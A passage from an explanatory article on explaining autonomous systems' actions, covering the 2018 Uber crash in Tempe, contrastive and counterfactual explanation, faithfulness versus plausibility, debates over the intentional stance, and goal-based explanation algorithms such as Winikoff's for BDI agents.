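# Explaining why an autonomous system acted: goals, observations, counterfactuals and concepts

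## What it means to ask a machine why

Explaining the behaviour of autonomous systems is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, which aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It concerns machines such as self-driving cars and drones, which choose their own actions as their surroundings change. One way to explain such a machine is to describe its internal parameters and computations. Another is to answer the question that a passenger, an engineer or an accident investigator would ask a human driver: "Why did you do that?" This kind of answer covers what the system was trying to achieve, what it observed, and what it would have done if things had been different.

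### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had equipped with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

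One way to explain why the car did not brake in time is to describe its internal mechanism. The sensors turned the scene into large arrays of numbers. If the software that classified objects was a trained neural network, as is common in such systems, it multiplied those numbers by many learned weights, layer after layer, and produced a score for each type of object. Further computations turned the types into predicted paths, and the paths into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. A full list of the weights and intermediate values would be exact, and anyone who repeated the arithmetic would find that it produced no command for hard braking, but few people who asked why the car did not brake in time would call that an answer.

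The NTSB answered differently, by setting out what the system detected, when, and what it predicted from each detection. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. After that, the detections came mainly from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the object | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
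| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The wrong predictions followed from how Uber had designed the software. The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its type. For example, it gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an unknown object no goal, so it treated the object as stationary. It also gave no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, although it could project a crossing from the person's speed if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did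 in Tempe. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, several of them apparently standing still.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds, that plan was no longer possible, and avoiding a collision required more than the maximum braking Uber allowed, 7 metres per second squared. A rule called "action suppression" then held back the brakes for one second so that the system could verify the hazard or the operator could take control. Uber had introduced the rule because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. No alert sounded during that second. When it ended, a second rule allowed the system to brake as hard as its limits permitted only if this would prevent a collision, not merely soften one.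 The car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before impact, and it struck Herzberg at 39 mph.

This account also shows what a different rule would have changed. When action suppression began, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. Removing the one-second delay could therefore have reduced the force of the impact, but could not have prevented it unless Uber had also raised the braking limits. Changes earlier in the sequence matter more. After the crash, Uber altered the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes and can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. When Uber simulated the crash with a later version of its software, the system classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her.

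A system's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In some systems a single neural network is the whole policy, but the policy in Uber's car combined object classification, path prediction and explicit rules such as action suppression. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) also uses "policy" for norms that a programmer lays down, such as an obligation to stop when pedestrians are crossing. An *observation* is what the sensors deliver at a given moment. A *goal* is the state of affairs that an action is meant to bring about. The car's goal that evening was to complete a test route, and the system also assigned goals to the objects around it. A *concept* is a property for which people have a word, such as "bicycle" or "pedestrian crossing". We can read the table above only because the software sorted objects into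 categories with ordinary names, and many learned policies contain no such categories.

The remaining terms, *fact* and *foil*, are parts of the question. The fact is what the system did, which in Tempe was to keep going. The foil is the alternative the questioner has in mind. Tempe had several possible foils, and a true answer about one is useless to someone asking about another. The car kept going rather than braking four seconds before impact because the system had discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and had no goal of crossing to assign to her. It kept going rather than braking hard at 1.2 seconds because of action suppression and the rule against braking only to soften a crash. An unmodified Volvo might have stopped, but this one kept going because Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, whose radar could have interfered with Uber's own. If the foil is the operator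 braking, the answer is that she was looking down towards her phone.

### How people explain things to each other

Everyday explanations generally depend on a foil. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain events, and complained that most AI researchers had relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social, and that citing probabilities is less effective than citing causes. On this view, few people would be satisfied to hear that "bicycle" was the most probable classification unless they were also told why.

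The contrastive idea is older than its use in AI. The psychologist Hilton (1991), in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, wrote that every why-question has an implicit "rather than" built into it, and credited the underlying comparison between a target case and a contrast case to Hesslow's work in the 1980s. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, traces the argument back further, to Garfinkel's story of the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all.

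The philosopher Peter Lipton gave the idea its most influential form, the "difference condition", which Miller adopts. A good answer to why P happened rather than Q names something that caused P and points out that no corresponding event occurred in the run-up to not-Q. For example, 3.9 seconds before the Tempe impact, the car held its speed (P) rather than braking (Q). The cause of P was the system's prediction that the object would travel along the next lane. The corresponding event, a prediction that the object would cross the car's own lane, was absent. The dry road and the car's weight also affected how the car moved, but they would have been the same had it braked, so they don't explain the difference.

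Miller makes this precise with a structural causal model, which is a set of variables together with equations that determine the value of each variable from the others. A contrastive cause is then a pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩ that meets the following conditions:

- X = x is at least part of an actual cause of the fact;
- the foil is false in the actual situation;
- X = y would be at least part of a cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation that the model allows;
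- the two halves of the pair have no value in common;
- X is as large as it can be while meeting the other conditions.

In the Tempe example, X is the predicted path, x is "along the next lane" and y is "across the car's lane". A practical advantage of the definition is that the explainer needs to know only the causes that separate the fact from the foil.

Not everyone accepts that all why-questions work this way. Temple argued in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a compound event. Lipton replied that answering the compound question requires much more, a full account of both P and not-Q, and that people who ask "rather than" questions do not want this. Van Bouwel and Weber objected instead that some questions have no foil, and that people ask them out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. They held that the proper answer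 to such a question is an unbroken causal chain. The NTSB's table of detections looks much more like a causal chain than a contrast, which suggests that accident investigation needs both kinds of explanation.

Miller's second conclusion is that explanations are selective, because any event has many causes. Lipton pointed out in *Making a Difference* that the oxygen and the spark both caused the fire, but normally only the spark explains it. The NTSB also had to choose among the many causes of the Tempe crash. It named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and weak oversight of its operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. An engineer repairing the path prediction would select quite different causes from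 the same facts. Miller warns that cognitive biases influence such choices.

Explanations are social, in that people tailor them to what they believe the listener already knows. Uber's engineers knew about action suppression before the crash, so mentioning it to them would have explained little. For a newspaper reader, it may be the most informative fact in the case. No single text can therefore be the best explanation of an action for everybody.

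### Contrastive and counterfactual questions

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, a paper on software agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, Winikoff (2026) distinguishes "contrastive" from "counterfactual" questions. Writers on explanation often use the two terms interchangeably. A contrastive question asks why the system did one thing rather than another, such as why a car held its speed instead of braking. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened if the system had done something it did not do, such as braking at once.

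Miller draws a related distinction between imagining a different cause and imagining a different outcome. To test whether an event was a cause, one imagines it absent and asks whether the outcome would still have followed, as in "if the system had kept Herzberg's earlier positions". A foil is a different outcome, such as the one named in "rather than braking", with its causes left open. People often use both, since the usual way to find what separates fact from foil is to change possible causes one at a time until the foil results.

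Researchers use these terms differently. In his later paper, Miller calls "why P rather than Q?" a "counterfactual question", which Winikoff would call contrastive. Miller distinguishes it from a "bi-factual" question, in which both events happened, such as why the car braked for a pedestrian yesterday but not for this one today. People who supervise a machine over many trips are likely to ask bi-factual questions often, but Miller found no work in explainable AI that addressed them.

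### Three levels of causal question

Counterfactual claims are about events that never happened, so evidence for them is harder to obtain. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still uses these levels, presenting them as seeing, doing and imagining.

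Association is the lowest level. Its questions have the form P(y | x), the probability of y given that one observes x. In driving, for example, one could ask how likely the system is to brake when it classifies an object as "other". Driving logs are enough to answer this, because it concerns only which events occur together.

Intervention comes next, with the form P(y | do(x), z). This is the probability of y if someone sets X to the value x and then observes z. An engineer might ask how often the company's cars will hit something if the one-second delay is removed from the software. The engineer cannot answer this from the logs alone, because the delay occurs only in emergencies, so trips without it are mostly trips on which nothing went wrong. Their low collision rate would reflect the lack of danger and be little evidence of the delay's effect. To find that effect, the engineer has to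 change the software and test it, or reason from a causal model.

Counterfactuals are at the top. Pearl writes them as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′. In the Tempe case, the delay operated and the car struck Herzberg, and the counterfactual question is whether it would have struck her without the delay. Pearl and Miller both place "why?" at this level. Experiments alone cannot answer such questions, because nobody can rerun the same event with one thing changed. Pearl answers them with a model of how each variable depends on the others.

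Counterfactuals are easier to test on an autonomous car than on the patients and voters in Pearl's examples, because engineers can rerun the car's software on recorded sensor data with one rule altered. But once the altered software brakes, the recording no longer matches what the car would have sensed, and someone has to assume what the other people on the road would have done. Volvo made such assumptions when it simulated the crash to estimate what its own emergency braking would have achieved. It modelled 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle, and the car avoided her in 17 of them and struck her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provided evidence at the level of intervention by driving a standard Volvo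 of the same model towards a motorised dummy with a bicycle on a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The test supports Volvo's estimate, although it concerns how such cars behave in general, and the counterfactual is about one car on one night.

### Purposes and circumstances

"Why?" can also mean either "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Miller reports from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Physics explains why planets are spherical, but their shape has no purpose, whereas people make ball bearings spherical so that they will roll.

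Both senses apply to a car that stops at a crossing. "It stopped to let the pedestrians cross" is a teleological explanation, which cites the goal that the action served. "It stopped because pedestrians were crossing" is an explanation by circumstances, which cites events outside the system. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, call this second type "mechanistic". They define it by the pattern "x happened because y happened", and they elicited it by asking volunteers how the scenario had influenced the car. The label is misleading for anyone who uses "mechanistic" to refer to parameters and computations, as much of the work on neural networks does, because a pedestrian on the road is not part of the car's internal mechanism.

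The distinction between causes and purposes affects which counterfactuals are informative. Gyevnar and colleagues compare two statements about the same stop. "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" changes the circumstances and identifies a cause, but not a purpose. "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians" changes the action and identifies the bad consequence that the stop was meant to prevent. Merhout and Inclezan derive purposes in the same way. To explain why a vehicle took road A, they suppose that it had taken another route. If the trip would have lasted longer, they infer that the vehicle took road A to save time.

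The Tempe crash raises the question of whose purpose an explanation describes. Uber's engineers used action suppression to prevent needless emergency braking, but that aim was theirs, and people disagree about whether a system made of parameters can have reasons of its own.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can have the right form, with a fact, a foil and a purpose, and still be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that researchers often conflate. The paper is about language-processing software, but its definitions also apply to cars and drones.

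Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the system's action, regardless of whether a listener approves of the explanation.

Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces people. An explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful (*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, 2020).

The Tempe records could have supported a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the end. But a report that it had failed to detect her in the dark would have convinced many people, because it was night, she wore a dark coat, and she becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about 2 seconds before impact. People's accounts of their own conduct can also be plausible but unfaithful. The operator told investigators that just before the crash she had been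 attending to the tablet that displayed the system's status. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that time, and a streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

In both cases, a log was available to check the explanation against. For a large neural network, there is often no such direct record, and researchers have no agreed measure of how good an explanation is. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a perfectly faithful explanation is probably unattainable, because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out. They argue that researchers should instead ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people act on it. If Uber had accepted the explanation about darkness, it might have bought better cameras and kept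 the software that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

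## Can reasons explain a system made of parameters?

Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, a policy made of one large neural network may leave no readable log. Nobody has labelled any of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, "child" or "slow down". Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether beliefs and goals can explain what such a system does.

### A car that slows near schools

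To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a company trains a network to drive by imitating recordings of human drivers, who slow down near schools. The recordings come from a town where every school has a marking painted on the road outside. Children and the marking nearly always appear together, so the network can imitate the drivers almost equally well by responding to either. It learns to respond only to the marking. When a passenger asks why the car slowed, the company answers, "It slows for children."

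| On the road | What the car does | What "it slows for children" predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Marking and children | Slows | Slows |
| Marking, no children | Slows | Keeps its speed |
| Children, no marking | Keeps its speed | Slows |
| Neither | Keeps its speed | Keeps its speed |

Suppose the company checks its answer against 1,000 recorded trips, and in 990 of them the marking and the children are both present or both absent. The answer matches the car's behaviour in 99% of the trips, but it is wrong in all ten where only one of the two is present.

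The company could amend its answer to say that the car slows in case children appear, which would explain why it slows outside an empty school on a Sunday. The amended answer would still not explain why the car keeps its speed when children cross a newly resurfaced road before anyone has repainted the marking. A passenger or operator who believed the explanation would have had no reason to intervene.

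### The case for explaining by beliefs and goals

The best-known defence of such explanations comes from Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He called this approach the *intentional stance*. He contrasts it with the *physical stance*, which predicts behaviour from the laws of physics, and the *design stance*, which predicts it from what the parts are for. His favourite example was a chess computer. An opponent who assumes that the computer knows the rules and wants to win can narrow its next move down to a few good ones, whereas calculating the flow of electrons would take far too long. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) explains that any object qualifies if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally,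 so it does not matter what the computer contains.

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, applies this to neural networks. He argues that an explanation is often good enough for judging whether an automated decision was justified if it has the structure of a belief-desire explanation, or something close to it, and predicts the system's outputs significantly better than chance. Part of his argument is a comparison with human officials. If a council bans tall buildings, residents learn more from the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority than they would from scans of the members' brains in the lead-up to the vote. If such reasons suffice for judging human officials, he sees no general ground for demanding more from a machine that does the same job. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, similarly argues that scientists can have rational grounds for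 trusting another scientist's classification of data, even though irrelevant features can unconsciously influence it.

Zerilli argues that something in our interpretation of a machine plays the role that a belief plays in our interpretation of a person, though he does not claim that networks literally have beliefs. One of his examples closely resembles the school marking. Researchers found that a network was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Saying "it believes that snow indicates a wolf" explains the classification by a belief and immediately shows that it was unjustified. Similarly, a defender of the intentional stance can say that the car "believes" the marking calls for a lower speed. The marking example therefore refutes one particular reason, but not the practice of giving reasons.

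An explanation may be useful to people affected by a decision even if it doesn't describe the model's internal logic. A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the inputs that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) consider a bank that refuses a loan. The applicant learns that her income was £30,000 and that she would have received the loan if it had been £45,000. If the bank recorded her income wrongly, she can contest the refusal without knowing how the model works. For the car, the explanation might be "If the marking had been visible, the car would have slowed." The parents of an injured child could use that sentence against a company that blamed the child for running out too late. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals may not be enough when people need to understand how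 a system works or the rationale for its decision.

### The case against

Many explanation methods fit a second, simpler model to the outputs of an opaque one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because a simple model that matched the opaque one perfectly would make the opaque one unnecessary. If the simple model matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and users cannot tell which.

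More damagingly, Rudin argues that the simple model can match the outputs while using different features. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, but not explicitly race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a simple model fitted to the predictions could give the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" and still reproduce the predictions fairly accurately. Rudin would call this a summary of predictions, not an explanation. Similarly, "It slows for children" summarizes the 1,000 trips very well but gives the wrong cause for the slowing.

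Zerilli agrees that citing race would mislead people to some degree, but he thinks the explanation would still be valuable as long as it predicted the scores accurately. This defence works for the 990 trips on which the marking and the children coincide. But people also want explanations so that they know what to expect in new situations, where a substitute feature may not coincide with the real one, so the school case supports Rudin on this point.

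Rudin's remedy, using models that people can understand directly, is harder to transfer to driving. She reports that three rules using only age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that takes more than 130 factors, but that evidence comes from tables of meaningful variables. She acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where interpretability is also harder to define, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy.

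Another objection is that a trained policy may have no goals. A chess program works toward a win, and a thermostat corrects departures from a set temperature. A network that learned from labelled examples merely reproduces the responses in its training data, so saying that it "wants" to do so adds little to saying that it does. Zerilli concedes that the desires of such systems are "somewhat trivial", but replies that their function still shapes what we expect of them. The school car learned by imitation, so its most defensible goal is "drive as the recorded drivers drove". That goal applies equally to every turn and stop. The drivers' purpose was to protect children, but the network could copy their speeds without acquiring that purpose.

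Training by reward would not settle the matter either. If the company rewarded the network for avoiding collisions, the reward would reflect what the engineers wanted, but on roads where every school has a marking, a policy could earn that reward by responding to the marking. Zerilli describes explanation as working backwards from a policy to the objective and circumstances that would make it rational. But several combinations of objective and circumstances can fit the same behaviour. For example, "protect children, who are nearby" and "obey the marking, which is ahead" both lead to a speed of 30 km/h.

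### What an engineer needs

In *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks* (2020), Zhou and Danks argue that what counts as intelligible depends on a person's goals. People affected by a system need to know which inputs would have made a difference. Users need to know what the system is for and when it works. For the school car, that includes its need for a visible marking. Engineers who want to change the system need to know the internal process that produces its behaviour. Zerilli also accepts that malfunctions may require this deeper explanation, and Dennett wrote that people generally reserve the physical stance for breakdowns.

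Some faults are easy to diagnose without examining the network itself. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, describes how Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway, an error that the moon's shape and colour explain well enough. He expects subtler errors to need more than this kind of explanation, and points to methods that isolate the parts of a network responsible for a given behaviour. Engineers can then alter those parts directly, but the many interactions within a network make side effects hard to predict.

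Engineers might repair the school car without such methods, by retraining it on pictures of children beside unmarked roads. They would then have to check that it had not begun to respond to something else often found near schools, such as a fence or a warning sign. Knowing the internal mechanism would help them find such substitutes, but they could find the original fault without it.

### Whether anyone needs an explanation

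A more radical view is that a system can deserve trust without any explanation. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) reviews four papers that argue against requiring explanations. One, by Durán and Jongsma, is based on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Another, by London, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. On his view, a treatment is justified by trial evidence that it helps patients.

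Buijsman also includes Robbins, although *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) is mainly about control. Robbins holds that people need reasons so that they can accept, challenge or overrule a decision. He argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the decision and its possible harm, whatever made it. When his daughter hits her brother, he wants to know why, and an account of how her arm moved would not satisfy him, but she doesn't need to give anyone a reason for suddenly starting to dance. By the same standard, a program that plays the board game Go need not explain its moves.

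Robbins sees a catch-22 in explaining harmful decisions. An explanation helps only if a person can tell acceptable considerations from unacceptable ones. But anyone who knows the acceptable considerations could write them into an ordinary program, which would make machine learning unnecessary. He concludes that machine learning should not be used for decisions that require explanations. Slowing for a child seems to be such a decision, so his principle would rule out using a learned policy for it.

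Buijsman replies that people can judge reasons without being able to write the rules. Most of us can tell whether someone drives well and for appropriate reasons, but could not fully describe how we drive. The school case supports him, because anyone can see that a painted marking is a poor substitute for children, even though nobody knows how to hand-write reliable rules for recognising a child in a camera image.

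He also doubts that overall reliability is enough, because it does not show which unusual cases a system will get wrong. The school car could pass a long test in a town with fresh markings. For a passenger who will travel only on those roads, that record may be better evidence of safety than any explanation, but it is not for a council about to resurface its streets.

### The experiment that would expose the error

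Engineers cannot separate the effect of the children from that of the marking using the recorded trips alone, because the ten trips that distinguish them may differ in other ways. Roadworks, for example, might have changed the car's speed. Engineers need to vary the two factors independently. On a closed course, they could drive the car through all four combinations in the table, using child-sized dummies and keeping the approach speed, lighting and surroundings the same. They would repeat each combination several times, in random order.

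The philosopher James Woodward, whose account Buijsman summarises, sets conditions for a proper intervention. Applied to the marking, they require that:

- the engineers' action changes whether the marking is visible;
- while they act, nothing else determines this, including the council's habit of painting near schools;
- the action affects the car's speed only through the marking;
- the action is statistically independent of other causes of the car's speed.

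These rules are easy to break by accident. A tarpaulin laid over the marking might make the car slow down, so the engineers should cover the marking with road-coloured paint instead, or lay the same tarpaulin on a plain road as a comparison. If they hid the marking only during the school holidays, they couldn't tell whether a change in the car's behaviour was due to the missing marking or the absence of children.

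If the car slows for the marking on an empty road and drives past the dummies when the marking is gone, the company's explanation fails. If it slows for either, the explanation is incomplete. If it ignores the dummies, the engineers should also check that the dummies look enough like children to the car's sensors. The engineers can run this experiment without knowing the parameters, but someone has to suspect the marking first, and examining the network's interior might give them a reason to.

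### Replacement, summary or hypothesis

Three positions are available to someone who explains a machine by reasons, and they carry different obligations.

If reasons *replace* mechanism, prediction is the only test of a reason. Dennett's view comes closest to this position, and Zerilli defends a limited form of it for judging decisions. Anyone who holds it must say in which situations a reason predicts well, and must drop that reason when another predicts better. Until the children or the marking appears without the other on some trip, both reasons are equally good, and on this view there is no further fact about which is the real one. The position offers little to an engineer who has to change the network.

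If reasons *summarise* mechanism, the system must contain something for them to summarise. "The car slows for children" is then true only if some part of the network responds to children and contributes to the slowing. Otherwise it is false, even when it predicts the car's speed perfectly. Anyone who offers a reason as a summary therefore needs to give evidence about the inside of the network and say what the summary omits. Such evidence is hard to obtain. Zhou and Danks wrote that deep networks were almost never intelligible at this level, and the newer methods that Buijsman describes have only partly improved this.

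The remaining position is that reasons are hypotheses to be checked against evidence about the mechanism or by an intervention. It requires the company to say what result would refute its explanation, and to call the explanation untested until someone has looked for that result. A successful test in daylight on a closed course would support the explanation only for similar conditions. The school case supports this position most strongly, because the position keeps the language that passengers and courts understand and makes the company look for situations in which the explanation fails. But testing takes time, and a passenger wants an answer within seconds. The company can give one that quickly only if it has tested the explanation beforehand or admits that it has not.

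## Answers drawn from explicit goals, beliefs and plans

The engineers testing the school car needed an experiment because nobody had written down the car's goals. For some autonomous systems, programmers specify the goals, the available actions and the conditions for each in a form that people can read, so a program can look up the reasons for an action instead of guessing them from behaviour.

In *Modeling and Reasoning about Explanation Requirements using Goal Models*, Liaskos, Mylopoulos and colleagues describe a car whose goal is to drive to Pittsburgh by 6 pm. Its subgoals include entering the highway, filling up when fuel is low, and ensuring safety. If a passenger asks why the car turned, the program can find the goal behind the turn and answer that the car needs fuel. It can also cite a rule about the order of steps, answering that the car entered the highway because it had to do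 so before it could drive towards Pittsburgh.

### The "why did you do that?" button

Many systems of this kind are belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A BDI agent's beliefs are the information it stores about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing, usually with partly completed plans.

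Several researchers and the engineering association IEEE have called for robots to have a "why did you do that?" button. *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, by Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, presents a prototype for agents written in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language. A Gwendolen plan consists of a triggering event, a condition and a list of things to do. While the agent runs, the software logs each new belief and goal, each plan whose condition held, each plan the agent selected and each action it performed.

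The program answers a question by working backwards through the log. The agent performed the action because it had selected a plan containing that action. It selected the plan because a new belief or goal had triggered the plan and the plan's condition held. The answer stops there unless the user clicks on one of these reasons to ask about it. In one demonstration, a user who asks why a robot lifted some rubble can then ask why the robot believed it was at position (5, 5).

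Koeman and colleagues also tried the prototype on software that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig. The software chooses a path based on the wind's speed and direction and the perceived tolerance for risk. A hand-written dictionary translated the software's internal code into phrases operators could read. The software's developers thought the explanations would be useful to expert operators, but nobody had yet evaluated them formally. The prototype also could not answer "why not?" questions, which is a limitation because an inspector who asks why the aircraft took one path is probably comparing it with another.

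### Winikoff's algorithm

Winikoff added the foil, using an algorithm that works on a *goal-plan tree*, a diagram with the agent's main goal at the top and actions at the ends of the branches. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. Some goals require the agent to complete every branch below them, in a fixed order or in any order. Others require it to choose one branch, and each of those branches can have a condition that makes it available.

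To explain an action X, the algorithm collects desires, beliefs and preferences, which are the concepts people use to explain their own choices. It then removes any that do not help explain why the agent did X rather than the foil F.

1. **Desires.** It collects the goals above X in the tree. It skips goals that involved choosing a branch, because the branch chosen is more informative. "I want to get office coffee" tells the listener more than "I want to get coffee".
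2. **Beliefs.** It collects the preconditions of X and of the actions before it, except those that an earlier step was bound to bring about. It adds the conditions on X and on the goals above it. Where the agent chose between branches, it also adds the conditions that failed and so ruled out the others.
3. **Preferences.** If another branch was available and the agent passed it over, the algorithm adds that the agent preferred the branch it took.
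4. **Filtering by the foil.** It removes goals and conditions that lie above both X and F. It also removes the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that someone who asks about X found nothing surprising before it. It keeps the reasons that bear on the choice where the routes to X and F separate.

Winikoff's example is an agent that fetches its own staff card in order to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts:

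- the agent wanted kitchen coffee;
- its own card was available;
- some staff card was available;
- Ann, a colleague with a coffee machine, was not in her office;
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

If a user asks why the system fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two parts of the explanation remain, that its own card was available and that it preferred that card. The preference adds little because the algorithm inferred it from the choice being explained. Winikoff notes that programmers can make such answers more precise by recording what each option offers, such as better coffee or a lower price.

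If a question names no foil, the algorithm finds every valid foil, meaning an action that the agent could have started instead of X at one of the choices leading to it. It combines the answers for all of them:

E(X/?) = ⋃ E(X/f), for every valid foil f

The set E(X/f) contains the reasons for doing X rather than the foil f, so the algorithm removes a reason only if it is irrelevant to every foil. The resulting explanation is safer than one based on a guess at a single foil, but it may be longer.

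### The search-and-rescue drone

Winikoff applied the algorithm to a drone that searches for people, guides first responders and delivers supplies. The table lists paraphrases of the algorithm's answers in three situations.

| What the drone did | Full answer | Contrastive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flew towards the depot after accepting a delivery | It had a task to guide the responder and a goal to support the rescue. The supplies were undelivered. It was not holding them and was not at the depot. It had no new requests, and its battery was not low. | It was not holding the supplies and was not at the depot. |
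| Gave the supplies to the responder | It was with the responder and holding the supplies. It had a task to guide the responder and a goal to support the rescue. The supplies were undelivered, its battery was not low, and it had no new requests. | Rather than flying towards the depot: it was with the responder, holding the supplies, and had not yet delivered them. |
| Flew towards a charging station after agreeing to guide a responder | Its battery was low. It had a goal to support the rescue, was not at the charging station and had no new requests. | Rather than charging: it was not at the charging station. |

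In the first row, the filter reduces seven reasons to two. Two likely alternatives to flying to the depot were picking up the supplies, which the drone could do only at the depot, and handing them over, which it could do only if it was holding them. Either would have served the same goals with the same battery charge, so the goals and the battery do not explain why the drone flew to the depot instead.

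The first two full answers also appear to misstate the drone's task as guiding the responder, when the drone had accepted a delivery. Software selected the reasons from the tree and a person put them into English, so the mistake could have come from a wrongly named goal or from that person's wording. An explanation drawn from explicit goals is faithful only if those goals are named accurately.

The last row shows that the usefulness of a contrastive answer depends on the foil. The answer is true, because a drone cannot charge at a charging station if it is not at one. But a responder who sees the drone leave is more likely to ask why it left instead of guiding her. It left because its battery was low, and the filter removed that reason. Participants in Winikoff's experiment preferred the full answer in this case. Winikoff suspects a mismatched foil in another of his scenarios, about a robot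 making pancakes, and recommends letting users state the foil themselves. However, the algorithm can use only alternatives that are in the tree, so it cannot explain why the drone did not send another drone in its place if nobody programmed that option.

### How much shorter the answers are

When a question includes a foil, the contrastive answer is a filtered version of the full one, so it cannot be longer. To measure how much shorter it is, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, up to five levels and up to five branches per goal. He based these settings on a 22-node tree from earlier research. For every action in every tree, he compared the full explanation with the contrastive one for each valid foil.

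When the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly constant as the full one grew. This is plausible because the filter removes higher-level goals and the preconditions of earlier actions, which account for much of the length of full explanations. Contrastive answers were also substantially shorter than full ones for two trees written for a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for logistics.

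The test measured how many reasons an answer contained, not whether anyone found them useful. The charging-station answer scores best of the drone's three contrastive answers because it contains only one reason.

### Behaviour trees: a reason and a change

Robots and computer-game characters often use a *behaviour tree*, which organises conditions and actions by the order in which the software tries them. The software signals the top of the tree at regular intervals, and the signal passes down through the branches. Each part that receives it reports success, failure or "running", meaning it has not finished. A *sequence* tries its branches from left to right and stops at the first that does not succeed. A *fallback* uses the same order but stops at the first that does not fail.

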